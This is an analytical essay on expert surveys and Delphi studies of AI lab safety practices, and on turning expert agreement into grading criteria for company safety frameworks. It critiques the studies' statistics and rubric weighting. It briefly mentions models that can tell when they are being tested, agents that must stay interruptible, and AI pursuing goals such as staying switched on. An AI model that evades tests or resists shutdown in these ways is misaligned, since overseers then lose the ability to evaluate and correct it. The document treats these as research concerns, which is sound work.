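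Both intervals also assume that the researchers chose respondents at random, which they did not. The calculation accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for whom the researchers invited or who chose to reply. The range of 90% to 99.7% is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in the 98% figure.

### Whether lab staff agreed more than everyone else

In *New Survey*, Schuett and colleagues reported mean agreement of 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. They also reported that lab staff agreed significantly more than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This result does not hold up against the paper's own figures. They took it to mean that the experts closest to the technology support the practices most, which would weaken the complaint that grading criteria come from outsiders who don't understand the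 companies.

The researchers compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs each member of the first group with each member of the second. U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group gave the higher rating, with each tie counted as half. If the two groups answer alike, U should be about half the number of pairs.

The respondents included 25 lab staff and 13 academics, which makes 325 possible pairs of one person from each group. U can't exceed the number of pairs, but Schuett and colleagues report a U of 325,295 for this comparison, about a thousand times that limit. They must have paired individual ratings instead of people. If every person had rated all 50 statements, there would be 1,250 ratings from labs and 650 from academia, or 812,500 pairs, and a U of 325,295 would be possible.

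Pooling the ratings makes the p-value too small. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups held the same views. The test assumes the 1,250 ratings are independent, as if each came from a different person. But someone who ticks "strongly agree" on the first ten statements will probably tick it on many of the next forty, so their fiftieth rating adds much less information than a rating from someone new.

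Statisticians often correct for correlation between ratings by the same person by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation. With 50 ratings each and an assumed, modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the true standard error is √5.9, or about 2.4, times as large as the pooled test assumes. A difference that looked like four standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00006, would then be about 1.65 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.10.

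The comparison between labs and civil society has a worse problem, because its reported U of 1,106,715 is larger than groups of these sizes could produce. Civil society also had 13 respondents, so even with pooled ratings the largest possible U is 812,500. The appendix lists only 11 people each for academia and civil society, which would lower the maximum to 687,500. The reported figure may be a misprint, or the researchers may have compared different groups from the ones they named.

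The means don't match the appendix either. Schuett and colleagues list each sector's mean for every statement, so a reader can average them.

| Sector | Overall mean as reported | Average of the 50 statement means |
|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 |

Academics now come first and lab staff second, with all three groups close together. Giving more weight to statements that more people answered does not restore the labs' lead, since the mean is then 1.44 both for lab staff and for academia and civil society combined.

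The different group sizes can't explain the mismatch, because the lab group has 25 people in both places. To pull the academics' average down from 1.45 to 1.16, the two academics missing from the appendix would have had to disagree with the statements on average, and disagreement was rare in this survey. The appendix's sector means are consistent with the published counts of answers on all 50 statements, so the mistake is more likely to be in the overall means. Only the researchers can confirm where the mistake is, because the public data have no sector labels.

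Until they do, a grader should not repeat the claim that lab staff were the strongest supporters. The corrected result is still useful because, if people inside and outside the labs gave almost the same average rating, the high agreement did not depend on having so many lab staff in the sample.

### Where labs and others leaned apart

The researchers also compared the sectors on each statement separately and found no significant differences, nor did they find any between men and women. These results are weak evidence that the groups agreed, because the tests could have detected only very large differences.

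One reason is the correction for multiple comparisons. If someone runs 50 tests at the usual 5% level and there are no real differences, two or three will come out significant by chance, on average. The researchers guarded against this with the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With 50 comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001, before any difference counts as significant. That is hard to achieve with 25 people in one group and 11 in the other. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be "capricious" in small samples and may miss real differences.

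Three statements stand out in the appendix. The figures are means on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

These are the only statements on which the gap between lab staff and the other two groups combined is more than twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce about this many among 50 statements, so each gap is a lead for a later survey to test.

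Pausing is the most interesting of the three because the labs are the ones that would have to stop. All 22 respondents from academia and civil society agreed with the statement, 20 of them strongly. Only two people in the survey disagreed, and the published means imply that both worked at labs. Still, at least 21 of the 25 lab staff agreed. The labs' lower mean suggests some reluctance among a few people. The statement left each respondent to decide what "sufficiently dangerous" meant.

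Lab staff were on average about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree" on notifying a state actor. They also agreed less than others with registering large training runs with a government (0.87 against 1.32). The survey did not specify which state actor would be appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that this made people unsure about registration. It could have affected lab staff more, since they would have to deal with whichever agency was chosen.

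Lab staff supported some forms of scrutiny more than other respondents did. They were more willing to let researchers from rival labs examine a model before release, and they rated giving independent researchers access to released models more highly (1.38 against 0.90). Some may have thought that only people at other labs had the skills to examine an unreleased model properly, while respondents outside the labs may have worried that labs would learn from each other how to build more capable systems. Only 18 lab staff and 12 others gave an opinion on scrutiny by rival labs, so a few different answers could have removed much of the difference on that question.

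The researchers also looked for camps that cut across sectors. They used k-means clustering, which groups respondents with similar answers, and included sector and gender in the data. The best fit had four groups, but these overlapped too much for the researchers to describe them as distinct. This is what one would expect if there was no organised camp of sceptics among the respondents, though a small one would be easy to miss in a sample of about 50 people.

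## Later surveys that asked whether the practices reduce risk

The 2023 survey didn't ask how much harm its practices would prevent. Uuk and colleagues put that question to experts in 2024.

### How the 2024 survey worked

Uuk and colleagues gathered measures in a literature review and kept those that met eight inclusion rules. The 2023 survey had no stated inclusion rules, and one of its reviewers criticised this. With written rules, a company can argue about why a measure is on the list. But the rules don't make the list neutral, because they can only select from published ideas.

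The researchers then tested a draft list of 37 measures on 15 people, and the final list had 27. Length mattered because they asked about four risks separately: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and discrimination. Judging every measure against every risk would take 108 ratings with the final list and 148 with the draft.

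They looked for specialists in each of the four risks as well as in AI safety. Of the 303 people on their list, 76 (25%) took part, compared with 55% in 2023. Only six of the 76 (7.9%) worked in industry, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs.

Only 76 of the 303 people invited responded. The highest agreement on any leading measure was 91%, or about 69 people if all 76 answered that question. Depending on the views of the other 227, agreement among all 303 could be anywhere from 23% to 98%. The same calculation for third-party model audits in 2023 gave a minimum of 54%.

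Respondents had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that someone competent oversaw them. This made the question clearer, because an expert who thinks that audits work but expects companies to cheat would otherwise not know how to answer. But the results therefore describe each measure at its best. A company that promises an audit in a voluntary framework, picks the auditor itself and answers to no regulator meets few of these conditions, so a grader can't assume that its audit would reduce risk as much as the audits respondents had in mind.

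Respondents could also mark a measure as not feasible, which the 2023 survey had not allowed. They chose ten measures they would prefer to see used together and could explain their answers in writing.

### What the 76 experts thought would work

The table shows the share of respondents who agreed that each measure would reduce a given risk. Each range runs from the lowest share for any risk to the highest. The 2023 column shows the share who agreed that AGI labs should adopt the practice.

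| Practice | 2023: labs should do it | 2024: it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 62–87% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | not asked | 51–78% |

Most respondents expected all four measures to help against all four risks. This supports a grading criterion better than the 2023 survey could, because these experts judged the effect of a practice and not just whether a responsible company would have it.

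How much they agreed depended on the risk: the figure for audits varied by 25 percentage points and the figure for thresholds by 27, although the measures stayed the same. An auditor who tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent has a fairly definite question to answer, but it is much harder to test before release whether a model will damage democratic debate, because the damage would depend on what millions of people do with it. A single grade for "external audits" hides this difference, so a grader who cites the 2024 survey should say which risk the criterion is about.

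Thresholds for intolerable risk are limits, set in advance, on how much risk from a model a company would accept. For at least one of the four risks, only about half of the respondents agreed that thresholds would help. The 2023 survey left thresholds out, so it has no figure to compare with this one. Support may have been lower because a threshold only helps if the company can measure the risk and acts on the result. A grader could still reasonably give thresholds a lot of weight, but would need to justify it on other grounds.

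Incident reporting, audits and pre-deployment risk assessments also appeared most often in the preferred sets of ten, each in more than 40% of them. Picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time, so these percentages are weaker evidence of support than the fact that the same three measures led on both questions. In their written answers, respondents emphasised outside scrutiny, testing before harm occurs, and transparency, which fits these choices.

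Uuk and colleagues warn that agreeing that a measure would work is different from endorsing it. An expert might believe that a ban on training larger models would make AI-assisted bioweapons less likely, but oppose the ban because of everything else it would prevent. Conversely, respondents to the 2023 survey could endorse a practice without thinking that it would reduce risk much. A criterion needs both kinds of support, but neither survey asked the same people both questions.

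### Why agreement fell from 98%

Several things besides the question changed between the surveys, so we can't conclude from the difference between the first two columns that up to a third of experts want audits but doubt that they work.

Nearly all the 2023 respondents had a record in AGI safety and governance, while the 2024 group included people who study elections, discrimination or infrastructure. If half of the 2024 respondents were safety specialists, 98% of whom still agreed, and 60% of the other half agreed, the combined share would be 79%, even if the new question had no effect on anyone. The smaller number of company employees in 2024 probably matters less, because lab staff and other respondents gave nearly the same average ratings in 2023.

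Uuk and colleagues also changed the practices. They specified that auditors should have suitable technical access, and they combined reporting incidents and sharing information about security into one practice. Some respondents may have objected to a detail that the 2023 survey left out. The "not feasible" option also gave sceptics a new way to answer.

The assumption of good execution should have raised the 2024 figures, because it removed one of the main reasons to doubt a measure. The change of question may therefore have lowered agreement by more than the table suggests, but there is no way to tell from the published shares.

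Practices that rank highest in one survey usually owe part of their lead to chance, so they tend to do less well when surveyed again. The 2024 figures are also less precise than they look. If all 76 people rated audits for the risk with the lowest share, 62%, the 95% Wilson interval for that share is about 51% to 72%, counting only random error.

A better test would be to ask a random half of one group of experts whether labs should adopt a practice, and the other half whether it would reduce risk. Any large difference between their answers would then come from the question.

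The 2024 survey is also not an independent check on the first one. Uuk and colleagues took some of their measures from the 2023 paper, and Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both surveys. Three of the other researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which ranks AI companies on safety. None of this suggests that they tilted the answers, but a practice that GovAI overlooked in 2023 was less likely to make the 2024 list. The fact that both surveys favour audits and risk assessments is therefore weaker evidence than if two unconnected teams had each drawn up their own list.

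### How a Delphi study works and how conformity enters

Neither survey let experts respond to one another's reasons. A Delphi study does, by running the survey in rounds. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), in which a panel chose ways to measure privacy in artificially generated data, shows the classic steps:

1. The organisers review the literature and turn its findings into statements.
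2. Each panellist scores the statements privately.
3. The organisers send the panel a summary of the scores and comments, without names.
4. The panellists score the statements again, and the organisers repeat the last two steps until they reach a stopping rule.

That panel needed three scoring rounds, and nobody dropped out. Organisers of a Delphi study can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers stabilise, or when the panel agrees, according to *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025).

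Anonymity is meant to stop a famous or forceful panellist from swaying the others. It also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. In a second round, the 13 respondents to the 2023 survey who answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management might have learned what it was from the reasons others gave.

But panellists can still see what the majority thinks. Someone who is unsure, busy or tired of being asked may move towards the group without learning anything. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), a Delphi study on robots that remove blood clots from the brain, finalised any question on which 80% of the panel agreed and sent the others back with the current percentage in agreement. On a panel of 20, a question with 14 people in favour stands at 70%.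 If two of the other six give way, it reaches 80% and is finalised.

The stopping rule can produce consensus even if nobody is persuaded. A question closes once 80% of the panel agrees, so agreement can't later fall below that level, while a question at 75% is asked again and may rise. If each of 20 panellists has a 75% chance of agreeing in any round, the panel has a 41% chance of reaching 80% in the first round and an 80% chance of reaching it within three rounds. Real panellists mostly repeat their earlier answers, so the true effect is smaller, but it always favours consensus.

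The cut-off for consensus is also a convention. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists medical consensus statements that used cut-offs of 75% for insomnia and 80% for concussion. By either cut-off, experts in the 2024 survey reached consensus on audits for some risks but not others.

Organisers could separate learning from conformity by showing some panellists only the written reasons and others only the percentages. If the second group changed their answers as much as the first, the reasons were probably not what persuaded people.

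A policy Delphi aims instead to bring out disagreement and the reasons for it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one with 29 European experts on AI governance, held over two rounds in mid-2024. Participants rated proposals separately for desirability and feasibility, among other things. Separate ratings would help graders, who need to know whether an expert who rejects a practice thinks it is a bad idea or just can't see how a company would do it.

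### What 272 experts expect of developers

The largest recent Delphi study on AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ran from September to November 2025 and recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some came through invitations and colleagues' recommendations, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel.

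The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they rated, among other things, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Companies that develop general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

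The study's strict rule for consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. For example, if 100 experts rate a developer's responsibility, and 65 choose 5, 28 choose 4 and seven choose lower ratings, the median is 5. The panel has reached consensus because 93 answers are within one point of the median and 65 match it.

The rule makes consensus easier at the top of the scale than in the middle. If the median is 5, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the panel is close to the 60% it needs. A median of 3 guarantees no such share, because the answers can spread out on both sides. Saeri and colleagues found that experts agreed most at the extremes. For example, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for actors but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The rule probably explains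 part of that gap.

Between rounds, the panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous written reasons. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers, which made it easier to keep an opinion than to change it and so worked against conformity. However, 58 of the 272 panellists did not complete all three rounds. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, the final round would overstate the panel's agreement.

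Saeri and colleagues also asked for the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They defined a catastrophe by examples such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one estimate for if things carried on as they are and another for if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and from 21% to about 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

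These experts therefore believe that mitigation can prevent a lot of harm, but that a lot of risk would remain. The survey did not specify the mitigation efforts, though, and Saeri and colleagues accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured mandatory audits and another better cybersecurity at hospitals. People asked to estimate a risk with and without precautions will also nearly always give a lower number for the second, since any other answer would look odd. The researchers did not ask which measures work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that. For now, a grader can learn from the result that experts expect developers to take the lead, but not what developers should do.

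Other researchers have used expert estimates of this kind to judge companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares estimates from a Delphi study with the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from false information at 51.9%, while 16% of the top 100 companies acknowledged the risk. Most of these companies use AI but do not build it, and acknowledging a risk is much less demanding than reducing it.

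### Researchers outside the safety field and staff inside the companies

The Delphi panel and the 2023 respondents mostly study AI risk professionally. Surveys of AI experts more broadly find less agreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other as an agent they might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

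The 2023 researchers had looked for distinct camps among their respondents and found none. Field asked about beliefs, not company practices, so both results can be right. People who disagree about whether AI could escape control may still agree that someone should test it before release. But they might want different tests, and they would probably disagree about how long a company should delay a release to run them.

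*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes some statements about what developers should do, like those in the 2023 survey, but they concern AI systems that could have feelings or other experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, 257 AI researchers gave a mean of 0.79 to the statement that developers should implement safeguards now against the harms and risks. The 50 statements in the 2023 survey averaged 1.39. The more speculative subject probably explains some of the gap, but the wording is as vague and easy to agree with as anything in the 2023 list. The researchers were about neutral on whether governments should regulate such systems now (−0.09), whereas the public was in favour (0.81).

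Agreement among practitioners can disappear when they have to choose between measures. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) asked AI developers in Europe about 19 ways of protecting privacy and found no major consensus on which were the most effective. Several said it depended on the situation. In a survey that rates each practice separately, respondents don't have to choose, so they can strongly agree with all 50.

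Experts also differ on what would count as proof that a measure works. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. About 91% of the sample came from North America or Europe. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than researchers in other disciplines did. For a practice like red teaming, a technical researcher may be satisfied when a model resists a set of attacks, while a social scientist may want to know whether fewer people come to harm. Both could agree that red teaming is effective while relying on evidence that the other finds unconvincing.

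Outside these surveys, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urges Washington to support an international framework, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

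That is many more people than the 25 lab employees who answered the 2023 survey, but a petition can't show what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many read the statement and declined to sign. It also gave people no way to record degrees of disagreement. The signatures do show that some employees support burdensome measures, provided that governments make competitors comply too. Participants at the 2023 workshop had raised the same condition.

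### The Singapore Consensus and agreement on research

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a second international meeting of AI safety researchers, which led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The Chinese participation sets it apart from most of the surveys, whose respondents came largely from North America and Europe.

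The contributors divided the research they wanted into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards that remain effective after someone modifies a downloaded model. The organisers describe the result as a scientific consensus and say that it is not a policy document.

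Contributors to a shared text don't rate it item by item, so there is no equivalent of the 98%. A contributor who doubts one priority can let it pass in a report of about fifty pages, and readers can't distinguish that from enthusiasm.

People also agree more easily on research priorities than on duties. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting research into better tests, and the organisers argue that such research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". If the company has a duty to test its models, however, it may have to postpone a release. So employees can sincerely support the whole research agenda while their company meets none of a grader's criteria.

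A research priority can count against a criterion. Most of the 2023 respondents said that labs should evaluate dangerous capabilities, while experts who want research into tests that a model can't recognize as tests presumably think that today's tests are not good enough. Both views are reasonable, because an imperfect test is often better than none. But a grader who gives full marks to any company that runs the tests takes only the first view into account. Similarly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classifies the durability of safeguards such as machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as a question without consensus. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found "significant disagreement" about whether current safeguards were appropriate or sufficient.

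The organisers in Singapore also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, companies did not use the methods, and more research would not have fixed that.

The meeting came closer to setting out duties in a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own, for example by using a computer. The report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure a person can interrupt it. A grader could turn several of these into criteria. However, the report relies partly on what leading developers already do, which raises the same concern about circularity as the 2023 list. According to the report, the evidence behind the principles also varies considerably.

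A survey can at least rank research priorities, which a jointly written text does less well. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas by importance, meaning how likely the work was to reduce harm significantly, and by how much progress $10 million could buy. The researchers encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. If each person rated ten, each area would get an average of about five ratings, so a single enthusiast could move an area a long way up the list.

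Chinese and American experts may find it harder to agree on duties than on research. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds only moderate or weak overlap between the two countries' positions on most approaches to governance. Chinese researchers may also see the risk differently. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew Chinese AI research communities described widespread scepticism that AI systems will soon improve themselves at explosive speed. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a few interviews, but people who doubt the scenario have less reason to want a threshold for it.

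More Chinese participation is coming, but graders may not be able to count it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), dated November, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu, and Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of its leaders. Some of those contributors only commented on the text, so being listed doesn't show which practices they would require of their employers.

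Governments might also rely on expert agreement directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when NATO members and China could safely relax a treaty that limits AI development. One option is to wait until a council of AI safety experts, appointed by the signatories, approves. Finke points out that someone must first decide what to ask the council, and that governments could disagree with its answer because they weigh the risks differently, for instance if some care more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control.

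## How agreement is turned into a grading criterion

A survey gives the percentage of experts who agree with a statement about a safety practice, but a grader has to mark one company's document. To turn the survey result into a criterion, the grader decides how much agreement is enough, rewrites the statement as a question about a document, describes better and worse answers, and chooses how much the question counts towards the total. Schuett and colleagues left these decisions to others.

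Third-party model audits are a good test case because few practices start with stronger support. The 2023 statement was that AGI labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models".

### Choosing how much agreement is enough

Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with the audit statement, and its mean was 1.80, so it passes any cut-off a grader is likely to pick. Whether statements about how a company governs itself pass depends much more on the cut-off. The table applies five possible rules to the published answers. The last column shows the results for the statement that labs should treat their own use of a model, for example to write code, much like a public release.

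| Rule | Statements kept (of 50) | Board risk committee | Chief risk officer | Internal audit team | Internal use treated like release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 1.5 | 21 | no | no | no | no |
| At least 80% agree | 38 | yes | no | yes | no |
| At least 80% agree, leaving out "I don't know" | 44 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 90% agree | 20 | no | no | no | no |
| At least 90% agree, leaving out "I don't know" | 28 | yes | no | no | no |

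A mean of 1.5 seems a natural cutoff because it is halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". It keeps most of the statements on testing, monitoring, security and emergency planning, but drops all those on who inside the company oversees risk. A rubric with this cutoff could give full marks to a company where the executive who wants to launch a model also approves its risk assessment. It would also omit internal use of models, which California's SB 53 now requires frameworks to cover.

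Even the count of 21 depends on rounding. Two of those statements have means of 1.49 and 1.48, which reach the 1.5 threshold only if the grader rounds to one decimal place, as Schuett and colleagues do in their discussion. Without rounding, 19 statements qualify, including two with a mean of exactly 1.50.

An 80% agreement threshold would include a board risk committee as a grading criterion but exclude a chief risk officer, although 30 people agreed with each. The difference arises because 37 people answered the question about the committee (81% agreement) and 38 answered the one about the officer (79%).

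The number of practices that qualify also depends heavily on how "I don't know" answers are counted. Leaving them out raises the number from 38 to 44 at the 80% agreement threshold and from 20 to 28 at the 90% threshold. One reason to leave them out is that someone who doesn't know what a chief risk officer does has not opposed having one. But a practice that many experts feel unable to judge has weaker support than one they all understand.

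No respondent said how many colleagues would have to agree before a practice became a criterion for grading companies. A grader could choose the cut-off by asking which mistake would be worse. Including a useless practice makes companies spend some effort on it and reduces the weight of the other criteria, while omitting a useful one means no company loses marks for lacking it. A grader who worries more about omissions should choose a low cut-off.

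### Writing a question that a document can answer

The audit statement concerns what a lab does, but a grader of safety frameworks looks at what a company has promised. A workable version of the statement might be:

> Does the framework commit the company to having an independent outside body examine every model above a stated capability threshold before releasing it to the public?

Nearly every phrase adds something to the original.

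| Survey wording | Criterion wording | What the grader has added |
|---|---|---|
| AGI labs should | Does the framework commit the company to | The company must promise it, in this document |
| commission third-party model audits | have an independent outside body examine | Paying an outside firm may not be enough if the firm depends on the company |
| powerful models | every model above a stated capability threshold | The company must say where "powerful" begins and make no exceptions |
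| before deploying | before releasing it to the public | Use by the company's own staff does not trigger an audit |

A stricter grader might reasonably want an audit before staff start using the model too, but the 98% agreement would be poor evidence for that. Of the 36 respondents who rated the separate statement on treating internal use like a release, 28 (78%) agreed.

The first row of the table shows the biggest change. In the first edition, in 2024, SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment, graded everything that companies had published. For the second edition, the researchers looked only at frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described searching for unforeseen harms, but if the practice is missing from the current framework, a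 grader can't tell whether the company still does it. Counting every publication would also favour large companies, which publish more.

A company that has outsiders audit every model gets no credit for it if it never wrote this into its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate such companies, but reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. The 98% of respondents endorsed a different claim. None of the 50 statements was about labs promising audits in advance, and the closest was about publishing the results of outside scrutiny afterwards.

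### Describing better and worse answers

A yes-or-no question would treat a vague promise and a demanding one alike, so graders usually define levels. The SaferAI scale has seven, from 0% to 100%. Here is an illustrative set for the audit question:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of outsiders examining models |
| 10% | A remark that the company values outside input |
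| 25% | Outside testing "where appropriate", with the company deciding when |
| 50% | A firm promise of an outside audit before the release of every model above a stated threshold |
| 75% | The same promise, plus minimum time and access for the auditor and rules on independence |
| 90% | All of this, and the auditor may publish its findings without the company's approval |
| 100% | All of this, and the company will not release the model until it has dealt with the auditor's serious objections |

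The survey statement comes closest to the 50% row, so a company that does what 98% of respondents asked for would get half marks. Whoever wrote the table chose the requirements for higher marks. Another grader, who opposed giving auditors a veto, could reasonably give full marks for the 75% row.

A survey could set the pass mark better than a grader working alone. Researchers would show experts the seven rows and ask for the lowest row they would accept from a company about to release a powerful model. If the median answer was the 75% row, that row would become the pass mark.

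The numbers attached to the rows are another addition. Moving from no mention to testing "where appropriate" adds 25 points, as much as moving from the 75% row to the top, even though the first change might not lead to a single extra audit. Stelling and colleagues put the closest levels at the two ends of the scale because they think distinguishing no mention from a token mention takes more precision than separating middling answers.

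Their general descriptions of the levels also focus mainly on detail. An answer earns 50% for "decent information" and 75% for "substantial detail". Detailed commitments are usually stronger, but a long account of a weak audit programme could outscore a one-sentence promise that an outside body must approve every release. Stelling and colleagues reduce this problem by marking down phrases such as "we may consider". They acknowledge that they grade whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

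In the GovAI rubric, each letter from A to F combines three judgements: how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A framework that earns a C, for example, satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and the effort behind it is slightly too low for the stakes. The three judgements can support different grades, since a small company may work very hard and still produce a document full of gaps. Alaga and colleagues expect graders to have trouble telling the middle grades apart.

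### Deciding how much the question counts

The 2023 respondents rated agreement, which is a poor guide to importance. Almost everything scored well, so the ratings barely distinguish vital practices from merely desirable ones. If a grader weighted all 50 statements in proportion to their means, the audit statement would carry 2.6% of the total, compared with 2% if every statement counted equally. The 2024 survey measured importance better by having experts pick ten measures out of 27, which forced them to leave some out. Giving each expert 100 points to divide among the practices would be more useful still.

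Stelling and colleagues chose their own weights. They gave each of their four groups of criteria (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) a quarter of the total, and weighted the criteria within each group by how important they judged them to be. Changing these weights can change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, largely because of its governance score. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 32%.

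Suppose the audit question makes up a fifth of the governance group, and so 5% of the total score. A company whose framework promises outside testing "where appropriate" gets 25% on the question, which adds 1.25 points to its score out of 100. The grader chose the threshold, the 25% and the 5% weight, and only the 98% agreement came from the experts.

Graders can also change a weight without meaning to, by splitting or merging questions. At least nine of the 65 SaferAI criteria involve outside parties, including separate criteria for checking the company's security, repeating its tests and reviewing its compliance. A grader who merged these into one question with the same weight as any other would make outside scrutiny count for much less.

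Some SaferAI criteria take the higher of two scores when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For instance, a company that doesn't test its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders do so. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents endorsed dangerous capability evaluations and 98% endorsed third-party audits. The survey didn't include a question on whether one could replace the other, so its results don't support this scoring rule.

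Alaga and colleagues set no weights, although they doubt that their seven criteria are equally important. They give the example of a framework with an F on the two criteria about whether it would work and an A on everything else, which they would not consider praiseworthy. For this reason they advise against a single overall grade. Readers may average the letters in their heads anyway, so they suggest a possible formula that multiplies the scores for the rubric's three categories:

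(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

Multiplying scores penalizes a low one much more than averaging does. A company with 20% for effectiveness and 90% on the other two criteria averages 67%, ahead of a company with 60% on all three. Multiplying gives the first company 16% and the second 22%. This makes sense, because a company gains little by faithfully following a framework that doesn't work. But the weights in this formula can't change the ranking, since they multiply every company's total by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power, such as by squaring it.

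### The GovAI rubric and its footnote

The rubric grades a framework in three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can confirm both. These categories roughly match the outcomes in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

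Expert opinion comes in under effectiveness, as part of a criterion called credibility, meaning how likely it is that the framework would keep risk acceptable. Alaga and colleagues give graders three indicators for it:

- **Causal pathways:** clear reasoning connects the company's threat models, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk.
- **Empirical evidence:** controlled experiments, case studies or similar work support that reasoning.
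- **Expert opinion:** people with expertise in AI safety or governance find the reasoning credible.

Alaga and colleagues mention the 2023 survey only in passing. After warning that experts may struggle to reach a consensus, they add in a footnote that the survey found remarkably high agreement on safety and governance measures. They cite it as a sign that experts can agree and don't use it to justify any particular criterion.

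A grader also could not use the survey to fill in the expert opinion indicator, because the indicator is about the reasoning in a particular framework and none had been published when the 51 respondents answered. To apply the indicator properly, a grader would have to show experts Anthropic's or Meta's framework and ask whether its safeguards would work.

Alaga and colleagues also argue that credibility is not necessarily tied to best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until developers can formally verify that they are safe. A company that did this would score badly on a checklist of the survey's most popular statements, because it would have no new models to audit, red-team or monitor. Conversely, following every recommended practice might still leave the risk too high.

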